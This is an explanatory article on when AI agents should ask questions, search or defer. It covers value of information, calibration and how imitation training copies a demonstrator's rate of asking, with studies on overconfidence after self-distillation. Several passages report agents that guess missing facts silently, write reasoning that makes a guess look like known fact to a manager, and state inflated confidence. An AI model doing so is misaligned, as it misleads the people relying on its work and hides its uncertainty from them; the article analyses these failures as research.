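# When an AI agent should ask, search or defer: matching information-seeking to its own uncertainty

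## Asking, searching and deferring: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a company's ordering system, so that it can carry out a task in steps. At any step the agent may lack something it needs. It can guess and carry on, ask a person, look the matter up, or hand the decision to someone better placed to make it. The last three options each take time, money or somebody's attention.

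Suppose the maintenance manager of a bottling plant writes, "Order thirty pump seals at the best price." An employee who has bought parts for the plant for years knows that it cannot wait longer than two weeks for seals. The cheapest supplier quotes six weeks, so she orders from the next cheapest without asking anyone. An agent with the same instruction reads the same quotes correctly but orders from the cheapest supplier, because the message did not mention the two-week limit that the employee knew from experience.

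*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a missing limit on delivery time as its running example. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the same kind in software, in which a coding agent had to write a function that sets up a document-search engine. Code elsewhere in the project wraps every search query in a fixed template before converting it to a list of numbers, and the search works properly only if the stored documents are wrapped the same way. No file in the project states this rule. The agent left out the wrapping and missed a second unwritten convention. Its code ran without an error but passed none of the tests. The agent never looked for the missing rules, and nothing in its written reasoning suggests that it noticed anything was missing.

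Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of Claude models, recommends thinking of the model as "a brilliant but new employee who lacks context". The comparison is good, but a model is usually less likely than a new employee to detect that it lacks context.

How often an agent should ask, search or defer depends partly on its *knowledge gap*, meaning what this particular agent doesn't know and would need to know to do the task well. The employee was right to ask no questions, but asking none would be wrong for an agent that had never come across the two-week limit. Conversely, an agent with the plant's whole order history may not need to ask a question that a newly hired buyer would have to ask. An agent *over-seeks* when it seeks information that isn't worth the trouble of getting, and *under-seeks* when it fails to seek information that is.

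### Three acts and what they cost

*Information-seeking* is any act an agent takes to learn something before it commits, whether asking a person, searching, or calling a tool such as a calculator. The definition depends on the act's purpose. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) illustrates this with a Rubik's Cube. Turning one face changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube over leaves the puzzle unchanged but shows a hidden side, which makes the next move easier to choose. The two kinds of act can look the same from the outside. For example, a buyer who opens a supplier's page may be checking a delivery time or placing an order.

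*Deferral* means handing a decision to a person or another system. An agent that asks how long the plant can wait still picks the supplier itself, while one that defers sends the manager the quotes and lets the manager pick. An agent can also defer to another model. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model keeps a running estimate of its chance of eventual success and passes the task to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected payoff.

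Current products already have much of what they need to ask users questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, note that the coding agent Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes.

As for the costs, Wang and colleagues charge for four things. For a single task the total is:

(*w* × periods until the task is done) + (*c* × searches) + (*κ* × questions submitted) + (*η* × questions answered)

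The four letters are penalties. If production has stopped until the seals arrive, *w* is high. *κ* is the penalty for interrupting the manager with a question, and *η* is the penalty for the time the manager spends answering it. These are separate because an agent can keep searching while its question waits. If it finds the two-week limit in an old order before the manager starts to answer, it withdraws the question, and only the interruption counts. While it waits, the agent can also work out freight and duty for each supplier, which doesn't require knowing the limit. These penalties can be weighed against the *value of information*, which decision theory defines as the expected improvement in the outcome of a decision from learning something before making it.

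Counting questions treats them all as equally burdensome, which they are not. "Two weeks or six?" takes a second to answer, and "Please describe your requirements" may take the manager half an hour. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore adds surcharges that depend on how demanding and how justified each request is, and then computes:

utility = reward for the task − *λ* × attention cost

Here *λ* is how much reward the user would give up to save one unit of attention. Trinh and colleagues observe that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

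Searching spares the manager, but it takes computing and time and may find nothing. Each failed search also makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old orders contain the delivery limit, and that one search finds it half the time if it is there. By the formula that Wang and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule, the chance that the next search succeeds is 25% at first, about 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

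Their model assumes that whatever a search finds is correct. In practice, a search can make the agent's choice worse. The agent might find a three-year-old order that allows eight weeks, from a time when the plant kept spare seals in stock. An agent that would have guessed "soon" from general knowledge now has a document that supports the wrong choice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) separates the problem of when to invoke a tool from the problem of how much weight to give the result when it conflicts with the answer the agent would have given without it.

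Deferring to a person takes up their time, deferring to a stronger model costs money, and both add delay. The person or model can also make mistakes, and not necessarily fewer than the agent would.

### Three things an agent can lack

An agent may lack **a fact about the world**, such as today's price for a seal or whether a supplier is still in business. Such facts don't depend on what the manager wants, and somebody has often, but not always, written them down where a search can find them. A software developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described project knowledge that passes by word of mouth. The developer could ask a colleague why the code looked as it did, but the model had no way to do so. Some teams in that study set up their agents to pause rather than guess when they lacked this kind of knowledge, so that a developer could find the right person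 to ask.

It may lack **the user's intention**. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a database request to count "quick pit stops" that does not define how many seconds count as quick. No amount of reading about motor racing settles what this user meant by the word. Their benchmark sorts such holes into three types:

- missing information, as with the pit stops
- ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", where users differ on which countries belong
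- contradictory information, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones

An agent can't see many of these gaps at the start. For example, it may discover that it needs a threshold only after it opens the database and finds a column of pit-stop durations.

Or the agent may lack **the result of a computation** that it can do, but not reliably. To compare four hundred quotes in three currencies, the agent has to convert each price and add freight and duty. It already has every input. A language model that does the sums as running text may still make a mistake, while a short program gets them right every time. The useful measure here is the *unaided success rate*, which is how often the agent gets a given task right without asking, searching or using a tool. Liu and colleagues describe a broader set of cases in which the agent has the evidence, but in a form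 that obscures what matters. The agent then needs to sort the evidence, redraw it or break up a total rather than gather more.

The kind of information an agent lacks suggests whether to ask, search or defer, but does not settle it. The manager's delivery limit is an intention, so the obvious step is to ask, but the limit may also be recorded in last year's orders or in an email. In the software project from *PRAXIS*, the template rule was a fact about the code, but reading the code did not readily reveal it. Trinh and colleagues want an agent to be able to tell, in the middle of a task, whether further exploration could supply the missing information or whether only someone else can.

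### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more information could remove. Randomness, which the technical literature calls *aleatoric* uncertainty after the Latin word for dice, is what remains when no information would help. The same probability can express either:

- A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and inspecting it beforehand leaves the chance at 50%.
- A coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails also has a 50% chance of heads, and one glance moves that to 0% or 100%.

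The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of randomness, a fair coin. But whether even a coin toss counts as random depends on what one assumes can be known. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone with a full physical description of the toss could predict it better than chance, so the distinction between randomness and missing knowledge is clear only within a given model of the situation. For a buyer with a web browser, the storm that may delay next month's shipment is random.

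Machine-learning researchers have often used "more information" to mean more data of the sort they already have. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that some ignorance can be reduced only by data from a different source. In the pump-seal example, the agent could learn the plant's limit by asking the manager, but not by reading ten thousand purchase orders from other plants. If "information" includes anything the agent could learn from any source, both sorts of ignorance count as epistemic.

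### Two properties of a confidence signal

An agent that seeks information only when it is unsure needs some signal of how sure it is, for instance a percentage attached to each answer. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers that carry 70%, seven in ten are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates the cases the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. Yona and colleagues show that a signal can have one without the other, with a model that attaches 0.6 to everything and is right 60% of the time. Take ten answers, six right and four wrong:

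- Agent A attaches 60% to all ten. Its calibration is perfect and its discrimination is nil.
- Agent B attaches 99% to the six right answers and 95% to the four wrong ones. Its calibration is terrible and its discrimination is perfect.

A developer can tell agent B to double-check any answer with confidence below 97%, and it will check exactly the four that need it. Agent A will check either all ten answers or none, whatever threshold the developer sets.

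The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that one would win, with ties counting as half, so agent B scores 1 and agent A scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so a developer who relabelled agent B's 95% as 0% and its 99% as 100% would fix its calibration completely without changing its AUROC. Relabelling would not help agent A, because its ten answers all have the same number.

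### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in stages. In *pretraining*, developers run a very large body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000 possible tokens at each step. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6.

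Pretraining gives a base model broad knowledge, but the model is often poor at specific tasks. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training it on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with an expert's response. The expert is typically a person, but Zeng and colleagues note that it can be a strong model. Training a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's outputs is called *distillation*. A *demonstrator* is the person or stronger model whose recorded behaviour the agent learns to copy.

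Supervised fine-tuning is a form of *behaviour cloning*, an older term from robotics and game-playing research for training a model to predict a demonstrator's next action or word. *LM-GRASP* (2026) defines the objective as maximising the log probability that the model gives to the expert's action in each recorded state. In supervised fine-tuning, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

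*Reinforcement learning* scores a model's own outputs and trains it to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores can come from a second model, trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This stage doesn't require demonstrations to copy, and the result depends on what the score rewards.

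For an agent, a demonstration is the log of a whole task. Search queries, tool calls and questions to a colleague appear in the log as text, and fine-tuning treats them like any other tokens, so the agent learns the demonstrator's habits of asking along with everything else. A log of the employee's order would include a comparison of quotes, the choice of the second-cheapest supplier and the order itself, but no question to the manager and no mention of two weeks.

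## Why imitation copies the demonstrator's rate of asking

An agent that learns from logs like the employee's will order without asking, whether or not it knows the delivery limit, because nobody in the logs asks.

Suppose the employee buys seals for many plants. Half of them keep spares and can wait eight weeks, so she orders from the cheapest supplier. The other half can't wait longer than two weeks, so she orders from the next cheapest. She knows which plants are which, but the logs don't record the limits or identify the plants. At the point where she places an order, the logs contain:

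- an order to the cheapest supplier in 50% of cases
- an order to the next cheapest in 50%
- a question to the manager in 0%

Behaviour cloning uses a logarithmic penalty. An agent that assigns each supplier a 50% probability has an average penalty of 0.69. An agent that assigns 45% to each supplier and 10% to asking has an average penalty of 0.80, so training removes the 10%. The second agent would serve the managers better, but the penalty only measures how well an agent predicts the employee.

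### Silent guesses and needless questions

A standard identity in probability describes what the trained agent does:

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*), summed over every possible *h*

Here *x* is the demonstrator's action and *h* is whatever the demonstrator knew that the agent can't see, in this case the delivery limit. The right-hand side describes drawing a limit at random, in proportion to how common each limit is, and then acting as the employee would if that were the limit. An agent that draws its actions from P(*x*) gets the same results as this procedure, however it works internally. It is as if the agent guessed the delivery limit at random and then ordered as confidently as someone who has bought parts for the plant for years.

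Having the agent write out its reasoning doesn't prevent this. If the employee's notes often include a line such as "they need these within two weeks", the agent will write that line about as often as she did. It then chooses a supplier that fits the line, because the line is now part of the text it is continuing. The log looks well informed whether or not the agent wrote the line, and a manager who reads it can't tell a guess from a known fact.

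A demonstrator who knows less than the agent causes the opposite problem. Suppose the logs come from a buyer in her first week, who asks for the delivery limit on every order. The trained agent has the plant's order history, where the limit appears dozens of times, but it still asks because the buyer asked at that point in every log.

The agent may also look up facts and then ignore them. The new buyer looks up each seal's material, but she doesn't know that the plant's cleaning fluid dissolves one kind of rubber, so the material never affects her choice. The agent may well know this from pretraining, but to predict her accurately, it has to look up the material and then ignore it when choosing. This wastes time and may lead the developer to think that the agent knows less than it does, though it is usually less harmful than a silent guess.

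The same demonstrator can cause both errors. An experienced buyer may know more than the agent about the plant but less about customs law. An agent that copies her asks too little about the plant and searches too much about customs. Its total number of questions and searches may still look about right.

Imitation can also give an agent the wrong rate of seeking when it has exactly the same information as the demonstrator. Suppose a bookkeeper and a language model work from the same invoices. The bookkeeper adds four-digit figures in her head, gets 99% of them right, and uses a calculator only for long columns. The model, which writes its sums out as text, might get 90% of the four-digit ones right. If it has copied her habits, it skips the calculator for those sums too, although it makes ten times as many mistakes on them. If the bookkeeper were the worse at arithmetic, the model would use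 the calculator too often. The right rate for the model depends on its own unaided success rate, and the developer can learn little about that from the bookkeeper's.

### Policy averaging

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a general version of the first half of this argument. They consider a teacher and a student, each with a *policy*, which is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. The teacher acts on the full situation *S*. The student sees only part of it, written *f*(*S*), so several situations may look the same to the student. Their proposition is that the student with the lowest average penalty has this policy:

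π_student(*o*) = E[π_teacher(*S*) | *f*(*S*) = *o*]

When the student sees *o*, it gives each action the teacher's average probability for that action across all the situations that look like *o* to the student, weighted by how common each situation is in training.

The proof starts by grouping the situations that look the same to the student. The student has to use a single set of probabilities for the whole group, so its average penalty there is the same as if it were predicting one teacher who used the group's averaged probabilities. By Gibbs' inequality, a standard result, this penalty is lowest when the student's probabilities equal those averages.

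Imitation copies asking like any other action, so the student's probability of asking is the teacher's average probability of asking across the situations that the student can't tell apart. The student's knowledge determines which situations go into the average, but ignorance doesn't in itself make the student more likely to ask. If the teacher never asks in those situations, the student won't either.

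The proposition assumes that the student can represent any policy that depends only on what it sees, and that training finds the best one. Real training only approximates these conditions.

Weihs and colleagues use *imitation gap* to mean the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy that the student learns. By this definition, a teacher who knows less than the student creates no gap. When the student sees everything that the teacher saw, the teacher behaves identically across each group, so the average is the teacher's own policy. The student therefore copies the new buyer exactly, including her needless questions.

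The "lighthouse" example shows what averaging does to a search. A student starts in the middle of a strip of nine squares, with a goal at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The student can see one square in each direction. A sensible student picks a direction, walks three steps so that it can see the end square, and turns round if the goal isn't there. It reaches the goal in seven steps on average.

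The teacher can see the goal from the start and walks straight to it in four steps. From the middle of the strip, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the imitating student chooses each step by a coin toss until it sees an end. That takes nine steps on average, and reaching the goal takes another four, for a total of 13. The imitator quickly falls further behind on longer strips, because the time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance. With 41 squares, the sensible student needs 39 steps on average and the imitator needs 381.

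In a second example, Poisoned Doors, a student faces four doors:

- The first opens only with a code, which never changes, and is worth 1 point.
- One of the other three is worth 2 points. Which one it is changes at random from one round to the next.
- The remaining two cost 2 points each.

The teacher knows which door is worth 2 and opens it every time. The student doesn't know, so it learns the average over rounds and opens each of the three unlocked doors with probability one third, for an expected score of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 of a point. Its best policy is to learn the code and take the certain 1 point behind the first door. The demonstrations never show this, because the teacher doesn't need the first door.

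Weihs and colleagues ran the example with a ten-digit code in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2, giving 59,049 possible codes. Pure imitation scored −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. Pure reinforcement learning scored 0, and combinations of the two reached −0.17. An agent that starts from imitation has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the right code by chance. Their remedy, which follows the teacher only where the student could reproduce the teacher's choices, scored 1.

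Unlike the two examples above, the one in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) includes an act like asking a question. It is adapted from a classic puzzle with two doors. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with gold behind it and loses 100 if it opens the one with a tiger. It can give up 1 point to listen first, which in the simplest version always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it never listens. The imitator doesn't know, but it copies the expert and never listens either. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the imitator's expected score is (10 − 100)/2 = −45 points, while an agent that listens gets 10 − 1 = 9.

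They also describe a fruit-picking robot. People can feel whether a fruit is ripe when they hold it. A robot with a camera and no sense of touch would need to turn a fruit it was unsure about to see the other side. Human pickers have no reason to do that, so their demonstrations don't include it.

More data doesn't solve the problem. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, split the student's penalty into two parts:

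penalty = (what remains because the student can't see what the teacher saw) + (what remains because the student fits the teacher's average imperfectly)

More logs of the same kind and longer training can reduce only the second part. In the seal example, the first part is 0.69, the penalty that remains even when the agent predicts the employee as well as anyone could without knowing the limits.

Choosing the demonstrations more carefully doesn't help either if the teacher never asks. Dai and colleagues prove that no reweighting of the teacher's examples can make the best imitator take an action that the teacher never takes. For example, if employees never ask questions in their logs, a developer could give the most careful employee's logs ten times the weight and still get an agent that asks none.

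### Experiments that vary what the teacher sees

The theory predicts that a student will do better with a teacher who sees only what the student sees, even though such a teacher is worse at the task. Researchers have tested this in small simulated worlds.

Weihs and colleagues built a two-dimensional lighthouse task and varied how many squares the teacher and the student could see. For each pairing, they trained 25 students by behaviour cloning and measured how long each took to reach the goal. Students came close to the best possible time when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but were much slower when the teacher saw even slightly further. However, the largest differences in sight did not always produce the slowest students.

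Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, found the same in a 13-by-13 maze. A student with a narrow view learned badly from an expert who always knew where the goal was, but learned well from an expert with an equally narrow view, who had to explore to find the goal and so demonstrated exploring. Their main interest is driving, and they give the example of a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The recorded driver could see far ahead and had no reason to slow down, so the car doesn't learn to.

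Meher, He and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Racing the Clock*. They trained a model to steer a simulated robot through houses and find as many objects of a given kind, such as chairs, as it could. One of two experts knew where every chair was. The other knew only about the rooms it had entered or seen into, and had some general knowledge of which rooms tend to contain chairs, so it had to search. Within 150 steps the informed expert found 91.3% of the objects and the searching expert found 45.7%.

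Their students ranked in the opposite order. Given 400 steps, the informed expert's student found 45.0% and the searching expert's student found 58.0%. Given 2,000 steps, they found 65.5% and 72.7%, each with a margin of error of about seven points.

This supports the prediction, with some reservations. The two experts also planned differently, one from object to object and the other from room to room, so their knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Meher and colleagues counted objects found, which measures success rather than how much each student explored.

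### Evidence from language models

An early test in language models concerned the answer "I don't know". Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, on trivia questions. They first had the model answer each question 12 times and counted the wrong answers, which gave them a direct measure of the model's own gaps. Then they trained three copies on different sets of labels:

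- In the first set, every question had its correct answer. The model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- In the second, the questions unfamiliar to this model had the label "I don't know", and the rest had correct answers. The model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar.
- The third set had as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but placed at random. The model said "I don't know" at a rate that had nothing to do with how familiar the question was.

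The first set resembles the logs of a demonstrator who knows everything, and the third resembles those of a demonstrator whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. The second and third models were trained on the same number of admissions of ignorance, but only the second model learned when to admit ignorance.

A companion experiment with multiple-choice questions shows the averaging more clearly. When half the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were B and half were C, the model learned this pattern, and its predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards 50% B and 50% C.

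More recent work uses *self-distillation*, in which a single model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as the solution to the problem, and the student copy learns to imitate the teacher without that information. Both copies start with the same skills and general knowledge, which makes it unusually easy to isolate the effect of the extra information.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. They varied how much help the model had and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column below divides their counts by response length.

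| Help given with the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response that the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

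When the model could see the full solution, it used 95% fewer doubt words. Much of that drop came from shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two thirds. It makes sense for a model to express less doubt when it can see the solution.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 800 of those responses, all correct, and tested it on AIME24, a set of problems from a difficult school mathematics competition. Its score fell from 54.79% to 20.21%. A copy trained on 800 correct responses written without help scored 51.04%, so fine-tuning on the model's own output was not the main cause of the drop. On MATH500, an easier test, training on the guided responses lowered the score from 92.19% to 65.52%.

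The guided responses contained less doubt and less working, so either could explain the fall in scores. Kim and colleagues therefore ran reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten doubt words alone. Scores fell again, though by less than under self-distillation, which suggests that losing the expressions of doubt causes some of the fall. The penalty also made the responses shorter, so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect.

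The study measures expressed doubt, not questions asked. The model had nobody to ask and nothing to search. A model that writes "wait, check that" is rechecking its own work, which is related to seeking information but different from it.

Models' stated confidence also rises after self-distillation. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence in each answer before and after this training. On science questions, one 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence rose from 90% to 97%. The teacher can see the answer, so it is right to be almost certain, but the student learns to copy that confidence without seeing the answer.

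Zhang and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that this kind of training causes severe overconfidence. The model's accuracy on the science questions rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48. The gap shrank at least slightly for both models tested, in both subject areas and under both versions of standard self-distillation. The models were badly overconfident before the training, and imitation raised their confidence when it should have fallen a long way.

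Dai and colleagues come closest to counting acts of information-seeking. They studied models that answer questions about large photographs, in which the relevant detail may be a distant sign that takes up about 1% of what the model processes. The teacher sees an enlarged crop of the right area, while the student sees the whole photograph and has a zoom tool. As in the calculator example, both have the same facts, because the crop comes from the student's photograph, but the student can't make out the detail without zooming.

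Before this training, the base model used its zoom tool on every question. Dai and colleagues tested four published models that had learned from teachers with the crop. These models used the tool on 7% to 59% of questions, and they answered "yes" to false statements about the photographs 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the base model did.

Less zooming isn't necessarily worse, since the base model may have zoomed too much and most of these students answered more questions correctly than it did. It matters more whether a student still zooms on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Dai and colleagues measured this by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The base model scored 0.56, barely better than chance. A student of the crop teacher scored 0.44, and one trained with a sharpened version of the teacher's answers scored 0.39. These students were slightly more inclined to zoom on questions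 they could already answer than on those they couldn't.

Two things complicate the result. The comparison is with the base model, but a student whose teacher saw only the whole photograph would be a cleaner baseline. Also, the prompts Dai and colleagues used to train the 0.39 student did not offer the zoom tool, so that student never saw a teacher decline to zoom. It learned to answer directly and kept doing so when it could have zoomed. Policy averaging doesn't account for this spillover, which suggests that demonstrations can suppress information-seeking even in situations they don't include.

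A direct test of the argument would use two groups of demonstrators who differ only in what they know. One group of buyers would get a sheet listing each plant's delivery limit, and the other would have to ask. Experimenters would train a separate copy of the same model on each group and count how often each copy asks about plants whose limits it doesn't know. No known published experiment has done this with questions to a person. The studies above measure success, admissions of ignorance, doubt words, stated confidence and zooming. In all the recent ones, the teachers also know more than their students, so the prediction that an ignorant demonstrator teaches needless questions still rests mainly on theory.

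### Where the argument weakens

A company's logs come from newcomers as well as experienced staff, and pretraining text comes from millions of people, many of them asking questions. So the training data usually includes at least some examples of asking.

Including logs from buyers who ask helps only partly. Suppose 80% of the logs come from buyers who know the delivery limit and never ask, and 20% from buyers who don't know it and always ask. If nothing else in the logs distinguishes the two groups, the agent asks 20% of the time and guesses the other 80%, although its own knowledge is the same in every case. The third model in the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues behaved similarly. If a log's wording reveals that the buyer is new, the agent can learn to ask when continuing such a log. But it is then matching the newcomer's knowledge, which may differ from its own.

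Variety probably helps most where people and models tend to lack the same knowledge. Few people know the population of a remote village, and few web pages mention it, so an agent that copies the average person's habit of looking up obscure facts will look up many of the facts it needs. Copying works much worse for a plant's delivery limit, which no web page mentions but the people who write the logs know by heart.

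Including some questions in the logs also helps later training. Reinforcement learning can make an occasional action more common if it is rewarded, but it has great difficulty with an action the agent never tries, such as entering the code in Poisoned Doors.

**The context may reveal what the demonstrator knew.** If each log included the delivery limit, the agent could see *h* and wouldn't have to guess it, and the sum over possible limits would reduce to a single term. Developers can help considerably by giving agents access to order histories, emails and project notes.

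The agent may also come across the information without seeking it. If every supplier's order form displayed the plant's delivery limit before the final click, an agent that copied the employee would see the limit in time to use it. Grislain and colleagues point to earlier work on such problems, where the student can succeed without departing from the expert's behaviour. In that work, imitation can succeed if the expert also shows what to do in situations that result from the student's own actions. The problem remains when the student has to do something the expert never needed to do.

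Nobody can write down everything an experienced employee knows, and an agent gets no error message when something is left out. The coding agent that missed the unwritten template rule had access to the whole project and still didn't notice that anything was missing. Full context also doesn't remove differences in skill, as in the example of the bookkeeper's calculator.

Copying an informed teacher's shorter, more confident reasoning sometimes helps. Self-distillation made models both more accurate and more concise in chemistry, tool use and coding.

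Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks were. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are of the same types. The coding set has 131 problems, which are used for both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 problems, and the tests use different problems.

Researchers tested this explanation by training on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning. On competition problems outside the training set, the students trained on the fewest problems lost the most accuracy, and even self-distillation on the full set left the model less accurate than before.

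This limits the argument but doesn't contradict it. When the same few kinds of problem recur, the student can learn what the teacher knew, and then the teacher's confidence suits the student too. An agent that trains on enough code from one project can learn that project's template rule and no longer needs to ask about it. But an agent can't learn a delivery limit this way if the limit varies by plant and the logs never mention it.

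## What a piece of information is worth before a decision

If a demonstrator's habits are a poor guide to when an agent should ask, it is better to compare how useful the information would be with the time and effort needed to get it.

Suppose the cheapest seal supplier takes six weeks to deliver. If the plant can wait that long, using this supplier saves $200 compared with the next cheapest. If it can't, production stops and the plant ends up $1,000 worse off than if it had paid for faster delivery. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely.

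| Order from | Plant can wait | Plant can't wait | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest supplier | +$200 | −$1,000 | −$400 |
| Next cheapest supplier | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose the next cheapest supplier, which has an expected value of $0. If it asks, half the time it learns that the plant can wait and saves $200, and half the time it pays for faster delivery and saves nothing. The average saving is $100, so the answer is worth $100. The agent should ask if the interruption costs less than that.

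Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formula, which goes back to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer:

V(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*θ*) U(*θ*, *a*), summed over every possible *θ*

value of question *q* = Σ P(*y*) V(*b_y*) − V(*b*), summed over every possible answer *y*

Here *θ* is the unknown fact, *b* is the agent's set of probabilities for it, and U is the *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is if the agent takes action *a*. V(*b*) is the expected utility of the best action given the agent's current beliefs. After the answer *y*, the agent's probabilities become *b_y*, and it can choose again. For each question it could ask, the agent subtracts the utility lost by asking from the question's value. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise acts.

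The manager's answer reveals the limit for certain, so $100 is the *value of perfect information*. No other source of information about the limit can be worth more.

Most sources are less reliable. Suppose the agent can instead look at an old order, which shows the right limit 80% of the time, whichever limit is right. If the order shows eight weeks, the probability that the plant can wait rises from 50% to 80%. The cheapest supplier then has an expected value of (0.8 × $200) − (0.2 × $1,000) = −$40, so the agent should still choose the next cheapest. It should also choose the next cheapest if the order shows two weeks. The old order can't change the choice, so it is worth nothing. If old orders were right 90% of the time, the cheapest supplier would have an expected value of $80 when the order showed eight weeks. That would happen half the time, so looking would be worth $40.

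The economists Radner and Stiglitz described this pattern in 1984. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that a little information hardly moves an agent's beliefs, so it won't change the choice unless the agent was already torn between two options. A quick search can therefore be a waste of time when a thorough one would be worthwhile. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the pattern depends on how the amount of information is measured. Under one natural measure, information has diminishing returns from the start.

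### Can free information do harm?

The 80% reliable order was worth nothing, but it did no harm. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched a proof in the 1920s, in a note later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a paper from 1931.

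Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the proof comes down to the order of two operations. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be what action *j* contributes to expected utility in the cases where the answer would be *k*. Then:

Σ over *k* of [max over *j* of *g*(*k*, *j*)] ≥ max over *j* of [Σ over *k* of *g*(*k*, *j*)]

On the left, the agent hears the answer before picking the best action for it, while on the right it picks one action for all the answers. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has heard the answer can still take the action it would have taken without it.

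The theorem has several assumptions that agents can easily violate. The information must be free, with no delay or annoyance, and getting it must not change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Similarly, a supplier may raise its price when a buyer asks whether it has thirty seals left.

The agent must also be sure that it will interpret the information correctly and then choose well. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he made sure he couldn't act on it. An agent that trusts documents too much has a similar problem. Suppose it treats the 80% reliable order as certain. Whenever the order lists eight weeks, the agent buys from the cheapest supplier, at an expected loss of $40. That happens half the time, so on average the free document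 costs the plant $20.

Some exceptions depend on the theory of choice. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by what it indicates about the world, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Suppose the predictor offers a free look inside first and is just as accurate about people who get this offer. After looking, the chooser would take both boxes whatever was inside, so accepting the look is evidence that the closed box is empty. A follower of evidential decision theory would therefore refuse it. Skyrms shows that the theorem does hold in *causal decision theory*, which rates an act only by what it brings about.

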